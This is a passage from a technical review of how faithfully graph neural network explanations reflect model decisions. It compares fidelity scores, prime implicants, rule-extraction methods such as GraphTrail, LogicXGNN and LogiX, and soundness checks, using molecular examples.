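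Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, put the existing scores into a common form that averages over many changes instead of making just one:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta(G,G')]\big),\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=1-\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta(G,G')]\big)$$

Δ measures how much the output changes between *G* and the altered graph *G*′, which differs from *G* only in *C* for Suf and only in *R* for Nec. Higher values are better for both, and their harmonic mean is the degree of faithfulness. If Δ is 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise, Suf cannot fall below 0.37 and Nec cannot exceed 0.63. Even a perfect explanation then has a faithfulness of only 0.77, so readers need to know which Δ a paper used before judging its scores.

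The result also depends on which changes the experimenter allows. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation can score well under one set of changes and get the worst possible score under another. In one of their experiments, the sufficiency of a network called CIGA rose from 65% to 73% when they only deleted edges, instead of also replacing *C* with the corresponding part of another graph.

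### Scores that ignore padding

Adding irrelevant atoms to an explanation should worsen its score. Under Fid⁺ it does not, as the whole-molecule row in the table shows. Azzolin and colleagues prove the same for RFid⁺, a variant that deletes each highlighted edge with a fixed probability. Highlighting more irrelevant edges doesn't worsen the score because it doesn't change the chance of deleting an edge that matters.

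Azzolin and colleagues solve this by deleting a fixed number of highlighted edges. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, and the classifier above depends on both bonds between nitrogen and oxygen. If *R* contains only those two, deleting one random bond from *R* always changes the prediction, and Nec is 0.63. If *R* contains all nine, the prediction changes in two cases out of nine, and Nec falls to 0.20. If the number of deletions grew with the explanation, padding would again not lower Nec, so they set the number from the average graph size in the dataset.

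A test of this used GSAT, the network that learns which edges matter as it trains, on an artificial dataset with planted motifs. When the explanations were enlarged from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, RFid⁺ rose only slightly, from 18% to 21%, while the version with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54% to 34%.

### Deletion creates unfamiliar graphs

Keeping only the nitro group of nitrobenzene reduces a nine-atom molecule to a three-atom fragment unlike anything in the training set. A network's output can change just because the fragment is so unusual. Suppose a network detects nitro groups correctly and then averages over the atoms. Its readout is 1/9 for nitrobenzene but 1/3 for the fragment. Training may not have produced a value that high, in which case it did not constrain how the later layers respond to one. If the prediction changes, the experimenter cannot tell whether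 the deleted atoms mattered or the graph was too unlike the training data.

Robust fidelity (RFid) reduces this problem by making smaller changes. RFid⁻ deletes a random subset of the edges outside the explanation, measures how much the predicted probability changes, and averages over many repetitions. If each edge has a 30% chance of deletion, nitrobenzene loses about two of the seven bonds outside its nitro group each time, so most of the molecule remains intact. Another approach replaces *C* with the rest of a different graph from the dataset. Both parts are then realistic, but their combination may not be. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) also addresses this problem.

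Gentler changes to a graph also reveal less about the model. Deleting edges, for example, leaves every atom in place, so it cannot show that a model is counting atoms. A score can miss an unfaithful explanation if the altered graphs stay close to the training data, or reject a faithful one if the changes are drastic, and no score avoids both errors.

### How self-explainable networks score

In many self-explainable networks, an extractor picks a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from it. Christiansen and colleagues were among the first to test whether this design makes the subgraph a faithful explanation. They tested GISST, which extracts a sparse subgraph, and the prototype networks ProtGNN and PIGNN, comparing each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. The table shows some of the results; the two versions of PIGNN use different kinds of prototype.

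| Network and dataset | Fid⁻, explanation | Fid⁻, random | Fid⁺, explanation | Fid⁺, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGNN+P, BBBP | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| PIGNN+T, BA-2Motifs | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN+P, BAMultiShapes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

PIGNN+P beats the random subgraphs on BBBP but not on the artificial datasets. On BA-2Motifs it classifies every test graph correctly, yet deleting its explanation changes its prediction for only 1% of them. GISST seems to do worse than random on BBBP, but its Fid⁻ has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the comparison is inconclusive. Christiansen and colleagues concluded that it is hard to call these networks faithful by design and that faithfulness depends heavily on the dataset.

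The random baseline is the most useful part of the study for later work. On MUTAG, ProtGNN scored a perfect 0.00 on a third measure, which compares predicted probabilities. Random subgraphs also scored 0.00, so the perfect score doesn't show whether ProtGNN's explanations are faithful.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype network may be faithful to its prototypes and lose that faithfulness when someone translates them into atoms and bonds. Azzolin and colleagues looked for causes in the architecture instead. They made up to four changes to each of several networks:

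- giving everything outside the explanation a weight of exactly zero
- pooling only the highlighted nodes in the readout
- giving the classifier the original node features instead of vectors that already contain information from the rest of the graph
- removing operations that combine distant nodes

Restricting the readout worked best, improving faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Exact zeros had mixed results. They raised the faithfulness of the RAGE network on BBBP from 33% to 46%, but on the planted-motif dataset they lowered GSAT's faithfulness from 61% to 24% and its accuracy from 92% to 53%. Even a network with all four changes can be unfaithful because the extractor still takes the whole graph as input. Altering an atom outside the explanation can change which subgraph the extractor selects, and this may change the prediction.

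Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an ordinary message-passing network gives every different graph a different embedding, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. Any deletion changes the predicted probabilities at least slightly, so every atom counts as relevant. Useful explanations of such networks have to allow for small changes in these probabilities.

### Minimal, prime-implicant and faithful explanations

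The two nitro groups in dinitrobenzene raise the question of what a good explanation should contain. One group is enough to justify the label, but only the two together account for everything that would have produced it. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, compare three definitions:

- A minimal explanation, which they call "trivial", is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph.
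- A prime implicant is a subgraph that guarantees the label however much of the rest of the graph is present, and from which nothing can be removed without losing that guarantee.
- A faithful explanation is both sufficient and necessary.

They illustrate the difference with two classifiers applied to a triangle. One accepts any graph that has an edge, and the other accepts only graphs without isolated nodes. A single edge with its two end nodes passes both, so it is a minimal explanation for both and can't be used to tell the two classifiers apart.

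The prime implicants do differ. One edge is enough to guarantee "has an edge", but not "no isolated nodes", because adding the third node without its edges would leave it isolated. Two edges guarantee "no isolated nodes" because they cover all three nodes. In larger graphs, the explanation for "no isolated nodes" grows with the number of nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, training pushes networks such as GSAT and GISST towards minimal explanations. If the true rule only requires something to be present, such as a nitro group, minimal explanations of positive predictions are also prime implicants. This supports using these networks to find motifs. The result does not extend to rules with "no" or "every", such as the clause "a nitro group and no carboxylic acid".

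Both scores depend on prime implicants. An explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and its necessity is above zero only if it overlaps every prime implicant. Dinitrobenzene has one prime implicant for each nitro group, so highlighting a single group gives full sufficiency and zero necessity. For the rule "has an edge", every edge is a prime implicant, so the most faithful explanation is the entire graph.

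Finding prime implicants takes a lot of computation in general because it can require running the model on every subgraph. An average Mutagenicity molecule has 31 bonds, which allows about two billion subsets of bonds.

### A rule alongside the subgraph

Some decisions can't be explained by highlighting a subgraph. If a graph is positive because it has more red nodes than blue ones, highlighting nodes doesn't show that the two counts were compared. Azzolin and colleagues therefore designed the Dual-Channel network, which combines a self-explainable network for motifs with a simple linear model of the summed node features. A small logic-based network combines their outputs and learns which of the two to use.

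On an artificial dataset where the label depends on which of two colours is more common, the network learned to use only the linear model and reached 100% accuracy. When the label required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, it used both channels, and switching off either one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 60%. This tests whether a component of the model is necessary while leaving the input graph intact.

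The combination also scored higher after some changes in the data. Azzolin and colleagues tested the network on larger graphs and on graphs with a different background. Adding the linear model raised one version's score from 85% to 100% on the colour task, and from 55% to 93% on one of the tests involving cycles. On a third dataset, where only the motif mattered, the same version fell from 62% to 43% in one test. On five real datasets, adding the linear model changed the scores by two points at most. For AIDS, a dataset of molecules, a further experiment showed that a simple rule on the number of nodes, which no highlighted subgraph could express, is enough for a perfect score.

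### Masking patterns for a whole class

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, explain a whole class instead of a single prediction, which is closer to what a rule does. Their network, GraphOracle, collects subgraphs by random walks and describes each input graph by its similarity to each subgraph. Further layers turn these similarities into a prediction, and the last layer's weights rank the subgraphs for each class.

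To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues mask the similarities and leave the graph unchanged. Their Fidelity₊ is the drop in the probability of the true class when they mask the top-ranked subgraphs. Fidelity₋ is the drop when they keep only those subgraphs. They report the difference between the two, for which higher is better. With a quarter of the subgraphs marked as important, the scores in percentage points were:

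| Dataset | GraphOracle | ProtGNN | PGIB (another prototype network) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | 32.2 | −3.6 | −21.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 20.8 | −0.1 | −12.7 |
| BACE | 25.7 | −8.2 | 0.2 |
| BA-2Motifs | 12.6 | −10.5 | −2.6 |

GraphOracle's top-ranked features clearly matter to its predictions, but this doesn't show that the class depends on the subgraphs themselves. GraphOracle measures the similarity of two embeddings without checking whether a molecule contains the subgraph, so the similarity can be high even when the subgraph is absent. Most of the experiments also use two layers after the similarities, so the last layer's weights apply to mixtures of subgraphs, and nothing in the design ties each weight to one subgraph. The comparison with PGIB is uneven because the masking leaves in place PGIB's second set of features, which are specific to each graph.

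GraphOracle was more accurate than GIN on MUTAG, at 91.0% against 88.0%, but less accurate on Mutagenicity, at 76.1% against 81.9%.

### Explanations unrelated to the decision

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) provides the most serious evidence against subgraph-based explanations. It proves that several networks that produce such explanations, including GSAT, can reach the best possible loss with explanations unrelated to how the networks classify graphs.

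In the paper's main example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to map violet to "positive" and green to "negative". Accuracy is perfect because the extractor has already decided the label and encoded it in the color of the highlighted node, yet the explanation never shows a red or blue node.

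Common tests can fail to detect this. Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, and the extractor highlights green. Deleting everything except the green node leaves red and blue tied at zero, so the extractor highlights green again and the label stays the same. Fid⁻ is therefore 0, a perfect score. RFid⁻ doesn't detect the problem either, because deleting edges doesn't change the number of nodes of each colour. Deleting two of the red nodes reveals the problem, because blue nodes then outnumber red ones two to one and the label changes.

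Azzolin and colleagues turned this into a new score, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which looks for the worst case among all graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here *f* is the complete network, including its extractor, and *d* measures the change in the network's output. In practice, only a limited number of intermediate graphs are tried.

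To compare the scores, they trained networks to highlight irrelevant nodes and counted how many of these false explanations each score rejected. The training hardly affected accuracy. On MUTAG, for example, GSAT's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. The table gives the percentage rejected for GSAT, with up to 50 altered graphs per explanation.

| Dataset | Fid⁻ | Fid⁺ | RFid⁻ | Replace the rest | EST |
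|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| handwritten digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| film reviews | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

EST is the most reliable across the datasets, although it misses half of the false explanations in the first dataset. It can also reject faithful explanations when an intermediate graph is unfamiliar. Azzolin and colleagues accept this error because they consider missing a false explanation worse.

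False explanations also arose in normal training. On the red and blue graphs, one network reached 98.9% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes, and EST rejected 87% of its explanations. On MUTAG, EST rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations, many of which highlighted single atoms instead of functional groups. Some of those rejections may be false alarms, so 65% is not an estimate of how many explanations were wrong. A rejection rate of zero does not guarantee a useful explanation. On film reviews, GSAT reached a rate of zero by highlighting the entire graph.

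An explanation that agrees with experts can still be unfaithful. In a further experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to highlight almost exactly what people expected while also relying on features that the explanation left out.

### Why deletion tests misjudge rules

A decision tree over predicate counts has no separate extractor, so its decision cannot be hidden in this way. The complete rule is faithful by construction, but problems arise when someone converts it into a highlighted subgraph and runs a deletion test on that subgraph.

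Nitroethane is small enough to work through. Without hydrogens, it is a chain of two carbons with a nitrogen at one end, and the nitrogen has two oxygens. Suppose SymGraph uses one-hop neighbourhoods and has learned these two predicates:

- *A* holds for a nitrogen whose neighbourhood is a three-armed star with one carbon and two oxygens at the tips.
- *B* holds for an atom whose neighbourhood is a single carbon–nitrogen pair, such as a carbon whose only neighbour is a nitrogen.

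Suppose a rule classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it has at least one atom of type *A* and none of type *B*. Nitroethane has one atom of type *A* and none of type *B*, so the rule classifies it as mutagenic.

The condition *A* ≥ 1 has an obvious subgraph, the star of one carbon, one nitrogen and two oxygens, but *B* = 0 does not, because it requires that none of the five atoms be of type *B*. A reader who sees only the star might wrongly conclude that every molecule containing it is mutagenic. Nitromethane contains the star, but its carbon is of type *B*, so the rule labels it non-mutagenic.

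Now apply a deletion test to the star:

| Graph | *A* | *B* | Label under the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| nitroethane | 1 | 0 | mutagenic |
| end carbon deleted, star kept | 1 | 1 | non-mutagenic |
| both carbons deleted | 0 | 0 | non-mutagenic |

Deleting the end carbon, which lies outside the star, changes the neighbourhood of the other carbon from a path of three atoms to a pair. This changes the other carbon's hash and makes it an atom of type *B*, so the deletion adds a match for a predicate. The star therefore gets the worst possible Fid⁻, even though it is exactly what satisfied *A* ≥ 1.

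The last row shows the effect of highlighting only the nitro group. The nitrogen's neighbourhood shrinks to a path, so it no longer satisfies *A*. No proper part of nitroethane keeps the label, so the whole molecule is its only prime implicant. A deletion test would therefore reject any highlighting smaller than the whole molecule, even though the rule has only two conditions.

The low scores do contain some information, because deleting the end carbon produces nitromethane's skeleton, which the rule treats differently. The problem is that the picture leaves out *B* = 0, not that the rule misdescribes the decision.

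Deletion tests don't work for a rule made only of absences. Suppose a classifier labels a molecule as safe if it contains no chlorine. For nitroethane, any highlighted subgraph has a Fid⁻ of 0, because no fragment contains chlorine, and a Fid⁺ of 0, because deleting atoms can't add any. A random subgraph therefore scores as well as any other. Testing the rule requires adding a chlorine atom.

GDL patterns avoid the problem of changing hashes because a match survives any deletion outside the matched subgraph. But the subgraph explanation cannot show whether GDLNN's network relied on a pattern being absent.

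For rules, it makes more sense to change the predicate counts than to delete atoms. In the nitroethane example, the label changes if *B* rises from 0 to 1 or *A* falls from 1 to 0, and changing any other count has no effect. The two conditions are therefore sufficient together, and each is necessary. Some combinations of counts may not correspond to any real molecule, but this does not distort the result because the tree's rule applies to them in the same way. A builder can also compare real molecules that differ in one condition, such as nitroethane and nitromethane. If the rule has several clauses, a condition can fail the necessity test because another clause also holds, as with the two nitro groups.

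### Which rule-based systems report a score

Jeon and colleagues prove that PL4XGL's fidelity is always 0, and the GDLNN and ProgNet papers report measured fidelity. Geng and colleagues report no faithfulness score in SymGraph's main experiments. They argue that its predicates are transparent because SymGraph builds them directly from structure and features. This argument holds for the single tree if the reader sees the full rule, but it does not hold for the random forest.

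Ragno and colleagues measured how often TELL's extracted rules agreed with its predictions, but only for single layers and on data without graphs. Stacked logic layers, as in LogiX-GIN and LogiX-Me, need the same check on whole graphs because their values are only approximately binary. Deletion tests would not replace this check because they do not compare the extracted formula with the network. Developers can also run the displayed version of a rule on test graphs, which is the idea behind data-grounded fidelity.

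## Testing the rule in the form shown to the reader

A rule can match a network closely and still mislead its readers. On BBBP, a formula from the post-hoc rule extractor GraphTrail agreed with a network on 97% of graphs when a program evaluated its abstract symbols. When testers replaced each symbol with the subgraph that GraphTrail draws for it, agreement fell to 50%, the same as for a rule that always gives one answer. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. It presents a competitor to GraphTrail, developed by largely the same group as SymGraph.

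### From concepts to pictures

GraphTrail and its predecessor GLGExplainer turn pieces of graphs into abstract concepts, fit a logical formula over those concepts to the network's predictions, and then attach example subgraphs.

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, which takes subgraphs that another method has highlighted in individual graphs and clusters similar ones. Each cluster is a concept, and GLGExplainer illustrates it with the subgraphs closest to the cluster's learned prototype. *GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) builds its concepts from computation trees. A computation tree has a node at the root, its neighbours on the next level and their neighbours below, so it records what message passing can bring to that node. GraphTrail then searches over formulas to find a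 combination of concepts that matches the network.

The last step, showing the concept as a picture, can lose information even if the formula is good. Suppose a cluster contains 60 nitro groups, 25 nitroso groups and 15 aromatic amines, and the formula labels every graph with this concept mutagenic. The network may well do the same. But if the picture shows only a nitro group, a reader who looks for nitro groups will miss the other 40 cases.

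### How LogicXGNN builds and grounds its rules

LogicXGNN also explains a trained network, but its predicates have a concrete shape from the start:

1. Hash the shape of each node's *L*-hop neighbourhood, as in SymGraph.
2. Average the network's node vectors into one vector per graph, and train a decision tree to reproduce the network's predictions from these averages. Keep the vector entries that the tree uses, with their thresholds.
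3. Apply the same thresholds to each node's own vector, which gives a short string of 0s and 1s. The shape hash and this string together form a predicate, and a graph satisfies it if at least one node does.
4. Train a second tree to predict the label from the predicates that a graph satisfies. Its paths give a rule in DNF.
5. Ground the predicates. Where nodes with the same shape have different strings, train another tree to tell them apart by their input features, arranged by orbit.

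The paper illustrates this with five small graphs. The first tree selects a vector entry whose averages are 0.125, 0.12 and 0.117 in the three graphs with label 0, and 0.295 and 0.272 in the two with label 1. It sets the threshold at 0.18. The final rule assigns label 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours.

Step 3 does not preserve the network's reasoning exactly. The first graph has a node with the value 0.2, which passes the threshold, but the graph's average does not. The second tree has to correct for such differences. It learns only from graphs that the network classified correctly, so it has little chance to learn the network's mistakes.

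The wording of the rule also affects which graphs satisfy it. In both graphs with label 1, the nodes with two neighbours lie in triangles. Geng, Zhao and colleagues define a neighbourhood to include the edges between neighbours, so a program that follows their definition would test for a triangle. A chain of three nodes would fail that test, even though it satisfies the printed rule. However, the hashes in the example appear to ignore the edges between neighbours.

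### Data-grounded fidelity

Data-grounded fidelity measures agreement with the network after grounding:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D=\frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbb{I}\big(\hat y_{\text{rule}}(G)=y(G)\big)}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

Here *y*(*G*) is the network's prediction for a test graph, not the true label, and *w* is a weight for each class. The rule's prediction ŷ counts only if exactly one class's rule holds. Otherwise, the graph counts as a disagreement. The weights apparently give both classes the same total influence, since a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

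Suppose a network labels six molecules mutagenic and four non-mutagenic. The displayed rules are "contains this nitro group" for mutagenic and "contains this carboxylic acid" for non-mutagenic.

| Network's label | Only the mutagenic rule holds | Only the non-mutagenic rule holds | Both hold | Neither holds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| mutagenic | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| non-mutagenic | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

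The rules agree with the network on 4/6 of the first class and 3/4 of the second, so the data-grounded fidelity is (0.667 + 0.75)/2, or about 71%.

The next table compares fidelity (in per cent) before and after grounding. The network is a GCN, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, before | GLGExplainer, after | GraphTrail, before | GraphTrail, after | LogicXGNN, after |
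|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

LogicXGNN leads GraphTrail by 21 points on average, but by only 2.9 on BAMultiShapes. GLGExplainer scores zero on IMDB-BINARY because its rules never selected only the correct class for any graph, not because they predicted the opposite of the network. GraphTrail can't be penalized for failing to select a single class, because it produces a rule for one class and assigns every graph that doesn't match the rule to the other.

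The comparison favours LogicXGNN in an important way because its predicates are easier to satisfy. For the two older methods, a predicate is true only if the drawn subgraph occurs in the graph, whereas for LogicXGNN it is also true if a neighbourhood of the right shape satisfies the learned grounding conditions. That is reasonable when the reader sees those conditions, but it doesn't show how well LogicXGNN's drawn subgraphs would score alone. Geng, Zhao and colleagues also supplied GLGExplainer, which needs outside domain knowledge, with concepts learned by LogicXGNN, and they report LogicXGNN's best result over several tree depths. They give no score for LogicXGNN before grounding, so we don't know how much its score falls at that step.

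A rule can also have high fidelity to an inaccurate network. LogicXGNN reaches 100% fidelity on BAMultiShapes when it explains GraphSAGE or GAT, but both networks have an accuracy of only 47.5% there. They probably give every graph the same label, so a rule that always predicts that label would match them.

Geng, Zhao and colleagues describe LogicXGNN as 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. On Mutagenicity, GraphTrail took 33 times as long as LogicXGNN, which roughly fits that claim, but GLGExplainer took only 1.2 times as long. LogicXGNN also handled three datasets on which both older methods exceeded a 12-hour limit. Its fidelity was 87% on the largest, which contains 203,088 Reddit discussion threads, but only 60% on networks of Twitch users.

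### Coverage and validity

Validity is the share of an explanation's subgraphs that occur as real fragments in the dataset. Coverage is the share of a class's graphs for which the rule still predicts that class after the tester removes every invalid subgraph from the rule. Removing them prevents a rule from getting credit for an impossible pattern. For example, "contains no oxygen with five bonds" is true of every molecule, so a rule with that condition could be right about an entire class without describing it.

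All figures are percentages.

| Method | Coverage, Mutagenicity (class 0 / class 1) | Coverage, BBBP (class 0 / class 1) | Validity, Mutagenicity | Validity, BBBP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLGExplainer | 6.1 / 75.0 | no rules | 100 | no rules |
| GraphTrail | 0.0 / 78.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 61.9 | 0.0 |
| LogicXGNN | 80.1 / 82.6 | 47.9 / 98.2 | 100 | 100 |

Copying subgraphs from real molecules, as LogicXGNN does, makes 100% validity easy to achieve. GLGExplainer has perfect validity on Mutagenicity but a data-grounded fidelity of 39%, so real fragments can still make a poor explanation. LogicXGNN's coverage on BBBP is more informative, since its rules account for nearly all of class 1 but less than half of class 0.

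The meaning of each class label also needs checking. For the Mutagenicity dataset, label 0 means mutagenic in the LogicXGNN paper, but label 1 does in the SymGraph paper by Geng and colleagues, who may have recoded the data. A reader who applied the wrong convention would assign every rule to the opposite class.

### Accuracy below the original network's

The extracted rules are less accurate than the GCN on all three molecular datasets:

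| Dataset | Accuracy of the GCN | Accuracy of LogicXGNN's rules | Agreement between them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BBBP | 80.9 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 78.7 | 68.7 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 70.6 | 63.6 | 73.8 |

The accuracies on BAMultiShapes and IMDB-BINARY are identical to the fidelity scores, including the standard deviations, so they may be copying errors. The scores for the rules are also class-weighted, which may explain part of the gaps.

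If the Mutagenicity figures were plain percentages, the rules and the network would disagree on about 19 of every 100 molecules. The network would be right on 14 of those and the rules on 4 or 5. The rules can still serve as an explanation, because their purpose is to match the network, but a laboratory that replaced the network with the rules would lose about ten points of accuracy.

### Explanations edited by hand

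Geng, Zhao and colleagues traced GraphTrail's impossible subgraphs to a function in its public code. The function merges two copies of a computation tree, one with atom types and one with node numbers, and matches the nodes by their position in each copy's node list. The lists can have different orders, so atoms can end up in the wrong places. For example, if the nitrogen in a nitro group swaps places with an oxygen, the drawing shows an oxygen bonded to three other atoms. A comment in the code already marks the assumption about the order as incorrect.

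In the SymGraph paper, Geng and colleagues describe GraphTrail drawings with hydrogen atoms inside aromatic rings. Both papers, written by developers of rival methods, report that GraphTrail's developers told them such errors occur and that they had redrawn the subgraphs in their published figures by hand. The papers also report the GraphTrail team's argument that the drawings don't affect fidelity, which the team computes on the computation trees. That argument supports the score but doesn't help a reader who has only the drawings to go by.

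The results for rival methods also warrant some caution. The introduction to the LogicXGNN paper describes every GraphTrail subgraph for Mutagenicity as chemically invalid, but its results table gives a validity of 61.9%.

LogiX-GIN raises a similar problem, although its rules come from the classifier itself. Geng and colleagues found no script for summarising the rules in its public code, and the developers did not reply to their questions about the method. For BBBP, they therefore had to translate node numbers into elements on their own, and they discarded trivial results such as empty graphs and disconnected atoms. The patterns they kept included a six-carbon ring and a nitrogen–carbon–carbon chain. They checked the rules on 100 molecules that the model had classified correctly, so the check could not show how the rules behave on the model's errors.

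The ring cannot be an exact translation of a LogiX-GIN formula, because these formulas only count neighbours. A two-layer formula can express "a carbon with two carbon neighbours that each have two carbon neighbours". Every atom in a six-carbon ring fits this description, but so does the middle carbon in pentane, which is a chain. LIRIS describes LogiX-GIN's explanations as faithful to the network's internal computations. That could be true of the formulas but not of a summary that mentions a ring.

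Some edits shorten a rule without changing its predictions. LogicXGNN's printed rule for class 0 of BBBP includes the clauses (*p*₃₈ ∧ *p*₆₁ ∧ ¬*p*₅₄) and (*p*₃₈ ∧ *p*₆₁ ∧ *p*₅₄), which together are equivalent to *p*₃₈ ∧ *p*₆₁. Merging this pair and another like it reduces the rule from 18 literals to 10. A program can verify such an edit, but it can verify a redrawn picture only if there is a definition of what the picture means.

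### A logic layer fitted after training

*Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification using Logic*, by Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, introduces LogiX, which trains a logic layer to imitate only the final classifier of an existing network. That classifier takes one vector per graph as input, so the resulting rules refer to entries of that vector, such as "entry 7 is above 0.4 and entry 12 is above 1.1".

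The rules agreed with the network on 100% of graphs in BA-2Motifs, 96% in PROTEINS, 93% in MUTAG, 90% in Mutagenicity, 89% in BBBP and 88% in NCI1. These scores are not directly comparable with data-grounded fidelity, because they were measured before the rules were translated into subgraphs and give no extra weight to the smaller class.

To illustrate a clause, LogiX selects the nodes whose own vectors satisfy all its conditions and draws the connected pieces they form. But the rule applies to the pooled vector, so a clause can be true of the graph when no single node satisfies it, which leaves nothing to draw. With a sum readout, 30 atoms with a value of 0.1 each add up to 3, which passes a threshold of 2 although no single atom does. With a maximum readout, one atom can satisfy the first condition and another the second, without any atom satisfying both.

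Ragno and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may have no meaning that people can understand. They use the rules mainly to score the importance of individual nodes, and deleting the highest-scoring nodes generally changed the prediction at least as much as deleting those chosen by five other explanation methods. They also found that LogiX and GraphTrail identified similar patterns and agreed with the network about equally well. This result is more favorable to GraphTrail, but it again measures agreement before grounding. When they gave the nodes of BA-2Motifs random numerical features, GraphTrail found no rules, whereas LogiX still matched the network on every graph.

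### Sound rules

Fidelity is an average over test graphs. Soundness is stricter because it requires the model to predict the label on every possible input where the rule applies. A rule that agrees with the model on 99 of the 100 graphs where it applies has high fidelity, but the one exception makes it unsound. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, also define the converse, completeness, which requires the rule to apply whenever the model predicts the label. A rule that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the model.

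The networks in this study average over neighbours and have no negative weights. They are applied to knowledge graphs, which store facts about people, places and other entities. Few simple rules can be sound for such a network. If "a node with a red neighbour is positive" is sound, the network must label a node positive even when it has one red neighbour and a million uncoloured ones. The average over those neighbours is almost the same as if all of them were uncoloured, and the output approaches that case as the number of uncoloured neighbours grows. The network must therefore also label a node positive when all its neighbours are uncoloured. This means the colour makes no difference, and the rule "a node with any neighbour is positive" is also sound.

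The same restriction makes soundness easy to check. For a rule this simple, the tester builds one small graph containing only what the rule's conditions require. The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts the rule's label for that graph, because any larger graph that satisfies the conditions gives an output at least as high.

A sound rule can still be absurd. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, some networks had learned that everything is a publication, even though their average accuracy was 91.5%. On another dataset, Morris and Horrocks found an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions. Such rules reveal faults in a model that don't show up in its test accuracy. On a third dataset there were no sound rules of this kind, so a tester who requires soundness may have nothing to report.

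These theorems do not cover molecule classifiers, but the definition of soundness applies to any model. Each clause of SymGraph's decision tree is sound for the tree, since every graph that satisfies the clause gets the clause's label. A PL4XGL pattern is not sound by itself, because a higher-scoring pattern can override it. A chemist only needs a rule to be sound for all possible molecules, so it need not hold for graphs in which a node has a million neighbours.

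### Testing a self-explainable model

SymGraph's predicates require the whole neighbourhood to have a given shape, but the condition printed for BBBP leaves that shape out, so the printed form needs its own test. Geng and colleagues report no data-grounded fidelity, coverage or validity for SymGraph. Translating the predicates into SMARTS, the notation chemists use for substructure patterns, could also change what they match, because a SMARTS pattern normally allows extra atoms around a match.

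A builder can test any self-explainable classifier as follows:

1. Save the exact model and the explanation as readers will see it, including every drawing, caption and class name.
2. Ask someone who has not seen the code to turn the displayed explanation into a program. Wherever they have to guess, for example whether extra atoms are allowed or whether a count refers to atoms or groups, add the missing information to the explanation.
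3. Run both programs on the same held-out graphs. Count a graph as a disagreement if the displayed rules give no answer or several.
4. Report agreement for each class separately, next to the score of a constant answer and the accuracy of both programs on the true labels.
5. Measure agreement before grounding as well. If the exact formula matches the model but the displayed version does not, the fault lies in the translation.
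6. Check that every drawn subgraph occurs in the data, then remove those that don't and measure coverage.
7. Look for counterexamples to soundness. Add and remove groups in graphs that satisfy a clause, and check whether the model still predicts its label. Failing to find a counterexample proves nothing, so claim soundness only with a proof or an exhaustive check.
8. Record every manual edit and repeat the test on the edited version. If a shortened rule agrees with the model on 92% of graphs, print that figure beside it.

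## Checking rules against planted answers and chemical knowledge

A displayed rule can match its model perfectly and still be wrong about the task, because the model may have learned the wrong thing. To detect this, researchers need to compare the rule with an answer that doesn't come from the model. In artificial datasets, that answer is the rule the designers chose for labeling the data. For molecules, the usual substitute is a list of chemical groups that chemists already associate with the property being predicted.

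### SymGraph's rules for BAMultiShapes

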